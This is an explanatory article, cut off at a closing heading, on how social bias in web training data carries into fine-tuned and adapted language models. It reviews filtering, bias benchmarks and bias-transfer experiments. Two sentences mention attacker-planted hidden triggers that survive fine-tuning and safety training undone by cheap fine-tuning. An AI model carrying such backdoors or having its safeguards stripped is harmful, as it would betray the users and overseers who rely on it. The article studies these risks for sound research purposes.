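# How bias in web-scale training data reaches fine-tuned, prompted and compressed AI models

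## From web data to the models people use

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, mostly text or images from the web, so that people can adapt it to many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Chatbots, image generators and much of the software that now sorts, summarises and translates text are built on foundation models.

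Web data contains stereotypes and abuse, and it covers some groups of people much more fully than others. A model can learn these patterns along with grammar and facts, and they may then appear in a product whose maker never looked at the original data. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and which step contributes most. Some point to the first round of training on web data, others to the smaller datasets that fit a model to its task, and still others think the procedures for training and shrinking models add bias of their own.

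To see how the steps connect, suppose a vendor sells employers a program that reads every application for a job and ranks the applicants. Employers' use of language models for this work is growing quickly, according to *PopResume* (2026), a study of fairness in résumé screening.

### From web crawl to hiring tool

People write web pages for their own reasons, including news stories, forum posts, company sites and recipes. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies billions of these pages and gives the copies away, and many developers start with them. Three widely used training datasets (Dolma 3 CC, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu) all derive from Common Crawl. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on small language models, pooled these datasets with other sources and removed 11.6% of the text as duplicates, most of it overlap among the datasets derived from Common Crawl. A gap or slant in the crawl can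 therefore appear in models from otherwise unrelated companies.

The developer then filters the crawl. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole procedure that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, used for a family of language models. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. It dropped sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and every page that an automatic language detector did not label as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and deleting duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion.

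The team then scored pages for quality, using a classifier trained to recognise pages that resembled a set of good examples, which included chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The team favoured high-scoring pages, repeating some of them up to seven times, and raised the share of pages on science and software. The final mix held just under six trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

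Filtering web data affects whose writing a model learns from. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites an earlier audit which found that filtering a web dataset had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The developer's computers run through the mix and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors, and the team put the model's cost at $2.75 million, including later stages. The 47 days include "midtraining" on a further 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from datasets the team labels synthetic, which largely means text that other models wrote or rewrote. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It makes a poor assistant because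 it may well respond to a question with more questions.

The same developer usually also does the post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. It starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and earns a reward for those that pass a check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program runs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives the same order of stages for another fully open model.

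Much of the data at this stage comes from other models. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (weights), made by the Chinese company Alibaba, generated the preferred answers, and a much smaller Qwen3 model generated the rejected ones. The larger model also scored open-ended chat answers during reinforcement learning. Any slant in Alibaba's models could therefore enter Olmo 3 without passing through the Allen Institute's web data.

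The hiring tool vendor's work begins with adaptation, which is any step that turns a pretrained model into one for a given use. The two main methods are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning is further training of the weights on a smaller, task-specific dataset. The vendor might use 20,000 past applications together with the recruiters' decisions, which passes on the recruiters' habits to the model along with their expertise. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The vendor writes instructions, such as to score each application from 1 to 10 against the job advertisement, and perhaps adds a few sample applications with scores.

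The vendor often has little way to find out what went into the pretraining data. Islam and Zaman checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Releases that offered the weights but little else met 5.19 criteria on average, compared with 16.07 for those that also opened up their code and data. Only three of the 41 adequately described the mix of subject areas in the data, and only two described the mix of languages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, unusually, disclosed its pretraining data.

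Before release, the vendor or the original developer may compress the model to make it smaller or cheaper to run. They can store its numbers with fewer bits (quantization), remove parts of the network (pruning) or train a small model to imitate it (distillation). The employer then deploys the tool, supplies the job description and the live applications, and decides how far down the ranking a recruiter will read. A different organisation can run each stage, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, but the applicant deals only with the employer.

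### What the training rewards

In pretraining, a language model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so the penalty is close to zero when that probability is near one and becomes large as the probability falls toward zero.

In an invented example, theword after "the engineer said that" in the training text is "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.69. If it gives "he" a probability of 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.50, the lowest possible value. At 0.95, the penalty rises to 0.64. Training to minimize this penalty therefore pushes the model to match the proportions in the text, rather than even them out or exaggerate them.

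Real text is much more skewed. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, cite an English-German collection in which the masculine "der Ingenieur" was 75 times as common as the feminine "die Ingenieurin". But a model bases each prediction on the whole preceding passage, so a skew like this should matter most where the passage leaves the engineer's gender open. If an earlier sentence calls the engineer Maria, a good model will continue with "she".

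Some older models, such as Google's BERT, learned from a related exercise, filling in a word missing from the middle of a sentence. Researchers originally designed several of the standard bias tests for models of this type.

Image-text models learn from pictures and their captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training uses large batches of captioned pictures from the web. It adjusts both networks so that each picture's numbers move closer to those of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. A user can then label a new picture by writing candidate captions, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", and choosing the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

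CLIP learns the word "nurse" only from pictures that appeared next to it. If most of those pictures show women, CLIP will associate the word with women and may label a photograph of a female surgeon as a nurse.

### Representational bias and unjust outcomes

Representational bias is a distortion in how a model or its data portrays groups of people. Bommasani and colleagues divide it into misrepresentation, under-representation and over-representation.

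Misrepresentation covers stereotypes and hostile attitudes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that links the word "Muslim" with "terrorist".

Under-representation means that a group is scarce in the data or missing entirely. Yang and colleagues note that language detectors have labelled African American English expressions such as "finna" (about to) as non-English more often than their standard equivalents. If a detector with that fault replaced Olmo 3's English filter, it would delete some pages by African American English speakers before training began.

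Over-representation occurs when one group's outlook fills so much of the data that it becomes the model's default. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of BERT, which appears to encode an Anglocentric perspective. A similar default might lead the hiring tool to read a résumé from Ohio more accurately than one from Lagos.

Intrinsic bias is bias that researchers can measure in a pretrained model before anyone adapts it. Extrinsic harm is the harm people experience in a particular application. The two can differ widely because a statistical skew does not necessarily lead to unfair treatment. A model that predicts "he" after "engineer" may roughly match the make-up of the profession, and this tendency may never affect the ranking of applicants whose résumés clearly describe their experience. Bommasani and colleagues reserve the phrase "inequitable outcomes" for unjust treatment of people,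 especially where it compounds historical discrimination.

Unequal results are not always unjust either. Suppose that the tool ranks fewer women than men near the top for a job that requires a welding certificate. The method in *PopResume*, which follows US employment law, separates the part of the gap that comes from the certificate, a job-related qualification, from any part that comes from a stand-in for sex, such as a first name or a women's rugby club. The law can permit only the first part. This legal test is narrower than the standard of Bommasani and colleagues. If women in the area have had little access to welding courses, a gap that the law allows could still compound past discrimination.

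### Two ways to measure bias

One way to measure a model's bias directly is to compare the probabilities it gives to a stereotyped sentence and an anti-stereotyped one. For the test set in *StereoSet* (2020), Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy paid crowdworkers in the United States to write items about gender, profession, race and religion, and kept nearly 17,000. In one item, the blank in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" can be filled with "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) or "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score, *ss*, is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and the ideal score is 50.

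A model that chose at random would also score 50, which is why the fish is there. A second score, *lms*, records how often the model ranks a sensible ending above the unrelated one, and Nadeem and colleagues combine the two:

*icat* = *lms* × min(*ss*, 100 − *ss*) / 50

A fluent model with no lean either way gets 100, a random one 50, and a model that always picks the stereotype gets 0.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is a similar test made of 1,508 pairs of sentences that cover nine kinds of bias in the United States. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the group they name, for instance people who live in trailer parks and people who live in mansions. Unlike StereoSet, it holds the group words fixed and scores only the words that both sentences share, because a model may assign "John" a higher probability than "Shaniqua" simply because the name is more common.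 As with StereoSet, the ideal score is 50. BERT scored 60.5, and two other models of its generation, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1 and 67.0. The pairs also work with next-word models like those behind today's chatbots, according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025).

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, found that bias benchmarks such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs often lack a clear statement of what they measure. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, ran the gender items of both tests on BERT-era models and found a correlation of only 0.325 between the two sets of results, too weak to rule out chance. StereoSet's gender items focus more on personality traits, and those in CrowS-Pairs more on behaviour. After the researchers repaired faulty items and balanced the kinds of stereotype, the correlation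 rose to 0.667. A model's score therefore depends a good deal on which stereotypes the test includes. A low score also doesn't show that a model is capable or useful (*Beyond Bias Scores*, 2025).

The other kind of measurement compares error rates between groups on a finished task. In an invented example, the hiring tool wrongly rejects 20 of 200 qualified applicants from group A and 20 of 80 from group B. The error rate is therefore 10% for group A and 25% for group B. The tool's overall accuracy on these applicants, about 86% (240 of 280), would hide this difference.

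Equal error rates are one of several definitions of fairness, a point Yang and colleagues make about performance comparisons in general. Some researchers avoid having to judge who is qualified by submitting matched résumés under different names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan did in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

Tests on a task reflect what an applicant would experience much more closely than sentence pairs do, but they are worse at identifying the cause. If the vendor fine-tuned the model on past hiring decisions, the 15-point gap between groups A and B might come from those decisions, from the web data used to train the base model, or from both. Nadeem and colleagues gave this difficulty as a reason to test the pretrained model directly.

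## The case that the pretrained model decides

Testing a pretrained model for bias is most useful if the bias carries through to the products built on it. In the inequity and fairness section of their 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the pretrained model would largely determine many of the harms people experience from adapted models. They drew on about five years of research into what language software learns from text.

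### Stereotypes in word embeddings

Before foundation models, many language programs relied on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program computes from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar lists. The differences between lists also capture relationships, so subtracting "man" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen".

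*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied this arithmetic to a popular embedding built from Google News articles. The word that related to "woman" as "computer programmer" related to "man" was "homemaker". The stereotypes also affected words with no obvious connection to gender. "Receptionist" lay much closer to "softball" than to "football", and the researchers attributed 67% of its association with "softball" to gender.

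Counting word pairs can suggest the opposite of the association an embedding learns. "Male nurse" is several times as common in text as "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume, but the embedding placed "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also gave a hypothetical example of how such a bias could do harm. Someone searches for computer science students at a university, and two students' web pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. A search engine that used the embedding would rank John's page higher, because the embedding ties computing terms more closely to male names.

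Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, compared an embedding built from web text with psychological research on people. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can, and a quicker response suggests a closer association. The researchers used the similarity between word lists in place of reaction time. They scored each first name by taking its average similarity to pleasant words, such as "love", and subtracting its average similarity to unpleasant ones, such as "filth". They then compared two groups of names:

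effect size = (mean score of group 1 − mean score of group 2) / standard deviation of all the scores

The effect size, which can be at most 2, was 1.41 in favour of European American names over African American ones and 1.50 in favour of flowers over insects. The original tests on people gave 1.17 for the names and 1.35 for flowers and insects. The researchers warned against comparing the two sets directly, because one comes from human subjects and the other from groups of words.

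They also used names from an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, changing only the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, those names again lay closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. However, closeness to pleasant words was only a stand-in for getting an interview, since nobody had used the embedding to screen applicants.

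Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concluded that bias is the normal result of learning from human language, even when the algorithm is neutral. They published the work in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropping the word "necessarily" from an earlier title.

### Whose writing the web contains

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) examined the much larger datasets behind models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. They argued that size alone does not make a dataset representative, because people who are already prominent online have an advantage at every step of its construction.

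OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2 by following links that Reddit users had posted. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Moderation can also drive people off a platform. One researcher documented cases of Twitter users who lost their accounts after receiving death threats, while the senders kept theirs. People who move to smaller sites may drop out of the data, since a crawler is less likely to find a blog that few other pages link to.

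Filtering can narrow the selection further. For GPT-3, OpenAI favoured Common Crawl pages that resembled the Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia or a collection of books. Another dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excluded every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues expected this rule to suppress writing by LGBTQ people along with pornography. They gave no count, but the audit that Islam and Zaman cite is consistent with their expectation.

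Some skews in models resemble skews in text. BERT links phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words, and texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often. GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums, and models of this family can produce toxic text even from a harmless prompt. These parallels make it likely that the data contributed to the models' behaviour, but they can't establish how much.

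Bender and colleagues also worried that a model would preserve the attitudes of the period its data came from. They thought fine-tuning might bring the model up to date if someone chose the new data carefully. They advised developers to collect no more data than they could document.

### From latent bias to harm

Bommasani and colleagues treat intrinsic bias as latent, meaning that it harms nobody until someone adapts the model and uses it. Its effect then depends on the application. A model that handles African American English badly could disadvantage job candidates if an employer uses it to transcribe interviews, but the same weakness might make no difference in a program that sorts invoices.

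The report describes three kinds of extrinsic harm:

- **Representational harm** is a demeaning or distorted portrayal of people, such as a search engine's sexualised depictions of Black women or a translation program's use of "he" for a woman.
- **Abuse** is hostile language aimed at the user, such as insults from a chatbot.
- **Performance disparities** are differences in how well a system works for different groups. Examples include speech recognition that makes more errors for speakers of African American English and face detection that misses people with darker skin.

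Several of these examples predate foundation models. They illustrate the harms but are not evidence that pretraining on web data causes them.

### Data, modelling and modelers

Bommasani and colleagues trace bias to three sources. The first is data, which includes pretraining data, adaptation data and whatever users enter once the product is running. They concentrate on pretraining data as the main influence on intrinsic bias. They also note that a developer's choice of labels, and the prejudices of the people who apply them, can add to the harm.

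Modelling covers technical choices such as the training objective, network design and adaptation method. According to the report, existing work shows that foundation models amplify the biases in their training data, continuing a trend in earlier machine learning. The oldest study it cites for that trend, from 2017, examined image labelling. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) summarises that study as finding gender bias in the training datasets and more of it in the models. Bommasani and colleagues said that much remained unclear about which model properties cause amplification.

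They were more cautious about compression, writing that efforts to shrink models or make them more efficient "appear to amplify bias". They cited two studies, from 2020 and 2021.

The report also raised the possibility of feedback loops, in which a model changes society, which then supplies the next round of training data. If hiring tools favour men for engineering jobs, for example, employers hire more male engineers, company websites and news stories feature more of them, and the next web crawl collects those pages. The report said such loops may amplify bias further. Its evidence came from other uses of machine learning, where feedback had tended to worsen inequity.

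Modelers, the people who build and apply models, may overlook problems that affect a particular group if no one on their team belongs to it. Two possible examples in the report are careless handling of less common languages in multilingual datasets and undesirable biases towards disabled people in language models. According to the report, more representative teams might have noticed these problems earlier, but this effect is difficult to document.

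### The argument and its evidence

The report does not number its premises, but its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Toxicity and stereotypes in the pretraining data show up in the pretrained model.
2. Developers use the same pretrained model for many applications.
3. Adaptation is light compared with pretraining.
4. The pretrained model therefore largely determines many of the harms that people experience.

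There was good evidence by 2021 that pretrained models contained stereotypes and could produce toxic text. The embedding studies had found similar patterns in simpler systems, and StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs had found them in models such as BERT. Bommasani and colleagues went further and wrote that the properties of the data "will manifest" in the model and its adapted versions. But in the same passage, they said it "remains unclear" how the training data, including how it is selected, cleaned and weighted, affects the biases a model acquires. A developer who removed half of the toxic pages from a crawl would have had no reliable way to predict how much less toxic the model would be.

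The report called for scaling laws for bias to close this gap. Researchers had already found that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as the model and its training data grow, which lets them estimate a large model's accuracy from experiments on small ones. A similar law for bias would let a developer test several filters on small models before paying for a large training run. This would work only if bias also changes predictably with size. The report gives a reason to doubt that it does, since some abilities, such as learning a task from examples in a prompt, had appeared only in sufficiently large models.

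The claim that one model serves many applications had the firmest support. Bommasani and colleagues observed that almost all leading language systems of the time derived from a few models, such as BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and that Google used BERT in its search engine. Schneider (2022) adds in *Foundation models in brief* that applications can also become alike because their models share training datasets or come from the same few organisations. A bias in a shared model can therefore reach many products, but it affects each one only if it survives adaptation.

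The report said much less on this point. It said that adaptation "is generally intended to be lightweight", which describes what developers aim for. It also noted that some methods can match full fine-tuning while updating a thousandth as many parameters. But these methods work because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. The report added that further fine-tuning on carefully chosen data had some success in reducing harmful behaviour. Later experiments, discussed below, directly tested how much bias survives fine-tuning.

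Bommasani and colleagues therefore offered a forecast, writing that they "anticipate" that the model's internal properties will significantly determine many of the harms. In the report's abstract, they claim much less cautiously that all adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects. The forecast is easier to defend because, according to the same report, later stages also affect the harm. Biases introduced during adaptation help to determine it, and a model that can produce toxic text might be tolerable if the application developer takes suitable precautions.

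The argument also needs a link between the bias researchers measure in a model and the harm people experience. The report suggested that a central test of intrinsic measures might become how well they predict outcomes in applications, but it left the relationship between intrinsic bias and extrinsic harm to future work. It called tracing a harm to its source challenging but crucial, partly because responsibility and remedies depend on it.

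### A stronger version of the claim

Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, gave the idea a more alarming name and a wider scope. By "catastrophic inheritance" they mean the damage that flaws in pretraining data can do in later tasks, including security failures and poor accuracy as well as social bias. They define it with a formula:

*CI* = *g*(*D*<sub>down</sub>, *f*(*D*<sub>up</sub>, *M*, *A*<sub>up</sub>), *A*<sub>down</sub>)

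Here *D*<sub>up</sub> and *A*<sub>up</sub> are the data and training method for pretraining, and *M* is the model. The function *f* gives the resulting pretrained model. *D*<sub>down</sub> and *A*<sub>down</sub> are the data and method for adaptation, and *g* gives the harmful effect on the task. The formula doesn't specify how much each part contributes, so even this version of the argument allows adaptation to have a large effect.

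Some of their examples do support the idea that later models inherit flaws from pretraining data. CLIP's developers limited the imbalance in its training data by collecting at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each of 500,000 visual concepts, but many concepts had fewer. Chatbots and image generators that rely on CLIP then had trouble recognising or depicting rare concepts. This gap in the data clearly reached later products, although it concerns rare concepts in general rather than groups of people.

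Other examples are weaker evidence about social bias. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuned models inherit about half of the security vulnerabilities in their pretrained versions, some of which are hidden triggers planted by an attacker. A planted trigger may persist for different reasons than a stereotype that appears throughout the data. Chen and colleagues also mention a student who asked an AI program for a more "professional" headshot and got a picture of herself with lighter skin and blue eyes. A single case can't separate the effects of pretraining and later training.

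They also warn that fine-tuning may only hide the effects of biased data. One study they cite weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. This fits their view if the safety training had only hidden the harmful behaviour. But it also shows that a tiny amount of fine-tuning can change what users see, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining still determines how a lightly adapted model behaves.

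Chen and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear how biases in pretraining data affect a model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey, which covers research up to May 2025, states that models acquire biases from their training data and can pass them on to applications. It also describes the source and impact of those biases as "poorly understood".

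## The case that fine-tuning data decides

One way to check Bommasani and colleagues' forecast is to change the bias in a pretrained model, fine-tune the model as usual and see whether the bias in the result changes too. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) did this for two tasks in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Changing the pretrained model made little difference to the bias of most of the finished classifiers, and this bias followed patterns in the fine-tuning data more closely. But one bias they found did seem to come from pretraining, and simple repairs to the fine-tuning data failed to remove it.

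### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed and colleagues gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pretrained model carry over to the fine-tuned model, where they can harm people. They attributed what they called a weaker version to Bommasani and colleagues. This version holds that the pretrained model at least mostly determines the harm.

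The "weaker" version is in one respect the more demanding claim, since bias could carry over and still account for only a small part of the harm. In their statistical test of the strong hypothesis, Steed and colleagues required the pretrained model's bias both to predict the classifier's bias and to matter more than the fine-tuning data.

If the hypothesis holds, repairing one pretrained model could protect every application built on it. Otherwise, each developer has to look for bias in their own data.

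### Measuring bias before and after fine-tuning

The pretrained model was RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT with 125 million parameters. Its pretraining data included Wikipedia, books, news and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For each task, Steed and colleagues added a small layer that outputs a label and then fine-tuned the model on labelled examples.

In one task, the classifier reads an online biography and predicts the person's occupation, as a recruiter's search tool might. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the biographies from Common Crawl for *Bias in Bios*, and Steed and colleagues used over 400,000 of them, covering 28 occupations. The text given to the classifier leaves out the opening sentence, which names the occupation. Steed and colleagues also removed the pronouns, so any difference between men and women had to come from other clues, such as the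 word "mother".

For each occupation, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of its members whom the classifier identifies correctly. The measure of bias compares the rate for biographies that originally used "she" with the rate for those that used "he":

TPR ratio = TPR<sub>she</sub> / TPR<sub>he</sub>

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a lower ratio means the classifier misses women more often than men. With ordinary RoBERTa, the classifier correctly identified surgeons with he/him pronouns about 1.3 times as often as those with she/her pronouns, a ratio of roughly 0.77.

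To measure bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, the researchers used sentences such as "___ is a surgeon" and "___ applied for the position of surgeon", and compared the probabilities of the two pronouns:

pronoun ranking bias = log(*p*<sub>she</sub> / *π*<sub>she</sub>) − log(*p*<sub>he</sub> / *π*<sub>he</sub>)

Here *p* is the pronoun's probability in the full sentence, and *π* is its probability when the occupation is hidden as well. Dividing by *π* corrects for a general preference for one pronoun. In an invented example, a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.3 when the occupation is hidden, but gives "he" 0.8 and "she" 0.1 when the sentence mentions a surgeon. The score is log(0.1/0.3) − log(0.8/0.6), or −1.39, and a negative score indicates an association with men.

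The other task was to detect toxic comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, had worked with 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. A website that used a biased classifier to delete toxic comments could silence people who mention being gay or Muslim.

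Steed and colleagues tested for this with 50 words for identity groups. They measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments containing a given word, relative to harmless comments in general. (The paper's formula describes toxic comments that the classifier misses, which contradicts the paper's explanation.) For the pretrained model, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about members of each group, took the 20 most likely words and used another model to score how negative those words were.

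### Changing the pretrained model

Before any changes, RoBERTa's bias correlated with the classifier's, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity words. The bias transfer hypothesis predicts this, but a correlation can arise in other ways.

The researchers therefore altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. In the most drastic version, they skipped pretraining and started from random weights. In others, they added random noise to the model's word embeddings. For the biographies, they also used the debiasing algorithm SentDebias, which finds the directions in which embeddings differ by gender and removes each embedding's component along them. They applied it at up to 50 times its standard strength.

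The table gives the correlation Steed and colleagues reported between each altered classifier's bias and the ordinary classifier's. The last four rows show changes to the fine-tuning data.

| Change | Occupations | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise in embeddings | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise in embeddings | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias at 50 times standard strength | 0.96 | – |
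| Equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies | 0.94 | – |
| Toxic comments with identity words removed | – | 0.99 |
| All comments with identity words removed | – | 0.93 |
| All comments with identity words removed, no pretraining | – | 0.09 |

A high correlation means that the same occupations or words still fared worst. The correlation can be high even if the gaps change in size, but Steed and colleagues found that the overall distribution of the gaps changed very little.

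The occupation results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining determines a fine-tuned model's bias. The pronoun associations of a model without pretraining were almost uncorrelated with RoBERTa's (−0.08), but after fine-tuning, both models were biased against women in nearly the same occupations. Debiasing reduced the pronoun bias, but the classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female surgeons.

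De-Arteaga and colleagues had already found similar gaps in a much simpler program, which only recorded which words appeared in a biography and had no pretrained component. With names and pronouns left in the biographies, the program correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it identified, so a recruiter relying on it would start with a more male list than the profession itself. Across occupations, the gap between women's and men's true positive rates had a correlation of 0.85 with the percentage of women in the occupation.

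The toxicity results are less clear. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", didn't shrink and may have grown. Skipping pretraining also cut accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, while accuracy on occupations fell only from 86.3% to 80.4%. In the test set that Dixon and colleagues drew from the same source, only 9.6% of comments were toxic, so a program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have been right about 90% of the time. A classifier this inaccurate is a weak basis for judging what pretraining adds.

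### A shared cause

Altering the pretrained model has little effect on the classifier's bias, yet the two models' biases were correlated. Steed and colleagues proposed that both biases have the same cause. The pretraining text and the biographies both come from the web, and both reflect a culture in which people expect surgeons to be men. RoBERTa learns this pattern during pretraining, and the classifier can learn it again from the biographies, so the two biases would resemble each other even if none of the first survived fine-tuning.

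They tested this explanation with a regression, which estimates how closely each factor goes with the outcome while holding the other factors constant:

log(TPR ratio) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> × pronoun ranking bias + *β*<sub>2</sub> × share of "she" biographies + adjustments

The adjustments account for differences between sentence templates and between model versions. An increase of ten percentage points in an occupation's share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% rise in the TPR ratio. A reduction of 0.3 in the pronoun score, which measures the pretrained model's bias, went with a rise of only 0.5% in the ratio. Debiasing had achieved a reduction of about that size for nurses. The direction of the effect was also contrary to the hypothesis, since a weaker association with women went with slightly better recognition of women.

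In the unmodified RoBERTa, pronoun bias and the choice of template together explained about 3% of the variation in the TPR ratio. Adding the share of "she" biographies raised this to 50%.

For toxic comments, the fine-tuning data again had the larger estimated effect, but by a much smaller margin. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a word's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% rise in false positives. A typical increase in RoBERTa's negativity towards a group (one standard deviation) was associated with a 3.7% rise. The 3.7% figure pools several altered versions of the model, and in ordinary RoBERTa the same increase was associated with a rise of about 6%. For this task, then, the pretrained model's bias was still a useful predictor after the researchers accounted for the fine-tuning data.

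### Changing the fine-tuning data

The regression shows that classifiers treat women worse in occupations with few women's biographies, but not that adding women's biographies or removing men's would help.

Steed and colleagues discarded biographies of the more common gender until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, but the classifier's bias barely changed. If the share of women were itself the cause, raising it among surgeons from about 15% to 50% would have increased the TPR ratio by about a quarter and nearly closed the gap, based on the regression's estimate.

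Their explanation is that resampling changes how many women's biographies the classifier is trained on, but not the wording of each one. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that even after they removed names and pronouns, a program could guess a person's gender from the wording with up to 68.2% accuracy in a balanced test where chance was 50%. Words such as "husband" and "women" helped, and differences in what men and women in the same occupation specialise in may have helped too.

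Rebalancing worked better in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024), where the same kind of undersampling lowered the average gap in true positive rates from 7.85 to 5.60 for ALBERT, a pretrained model of RoBERTa's generation. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Most of the gap remained, but the reduction shows that the failure in Steed and colleagues' experiment doesn't apply to all pretrained models.

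The toxicity task gave the clearest sign of bias from pretraining. The researchers removed every comment that mentioned an identity word, so the classifier could not learn about those words directly from fine-tuning. With pretrained RoBERTa, the pattern of bias hardly changed. The classifier labelled the word "gay" by itself as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa had picked up the association from abusive uses of the word on the web. When they removed the same comments and also skipped pretraining, the original pattern disappeared.

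This is the kind of bias transfer the hypothesis describes. It can go unnoticed under normal conditions because the fine-tuning data produces the same bias. A model without pretraining developed the same biases as the pretrained one from even a small number of comments containing a word like "gay". A developer who deletes offensive examples may therefore leave the pretrained association in place, with nothing in the data to correct it.

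Adding harmless examples may work better than deleting toxic ones. In the comments that Dixon and colleagues used, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the words that were overrepresented in toxic comments. False positive rates then varied 29% less across identity words, while adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce the variation. However, the researchers used an older type of network, and Steed and colleagues did not test this method with pretrained RoBERTa.

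### Removing words that stand in for gender

Two years later, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, repeated much of the study with BERT. Their paper, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, also found that altering the pretrained model had little effect on the classifier's bias, and that equalising the numbers of men's and women's biographies did almost nothing.

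They then used BERT's embeddings to find common words in the biographies that lay close to "he" or "she", checked by hand that the words related to gender, and deleted the top 75 from every biography. The pretrained model was less biased in every occupation when fine-tuned on the edited text, and a model without pretraining showed almost no bias.

The researchers also tried a second way of choosing which words to delete, scoring each word by how far it lay along the line that separates pairs such as "he" and "she" in an older embedding. They could identify a person's gender from the average score of the words in their biography 96% of the time. Deleting the high-scoring words reduced the classifier's bias by about as much as the first method had.

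This supports Steed and colleagues' view that the wording of the biographies matters more than the number from each gender, and it gives developers something practical to try. But the title overstates the findings. The same edits that nearly eliminated bias in the model without pretraining left some in the pretrained model, which suggests that part of the bias came from pretraining. For toxic comments, deleting mentions of identity groups again failed with a pretrained model. Baksi and colleagues write in the abstract that even slight changes in co-occurrence have a significant effect on bias, but they found otherwise in their own rebalancing experiment. They also don't discuss whether deleting the 75 words made the classifier less accurate, which an employer would want to know.

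### How far the finding extends

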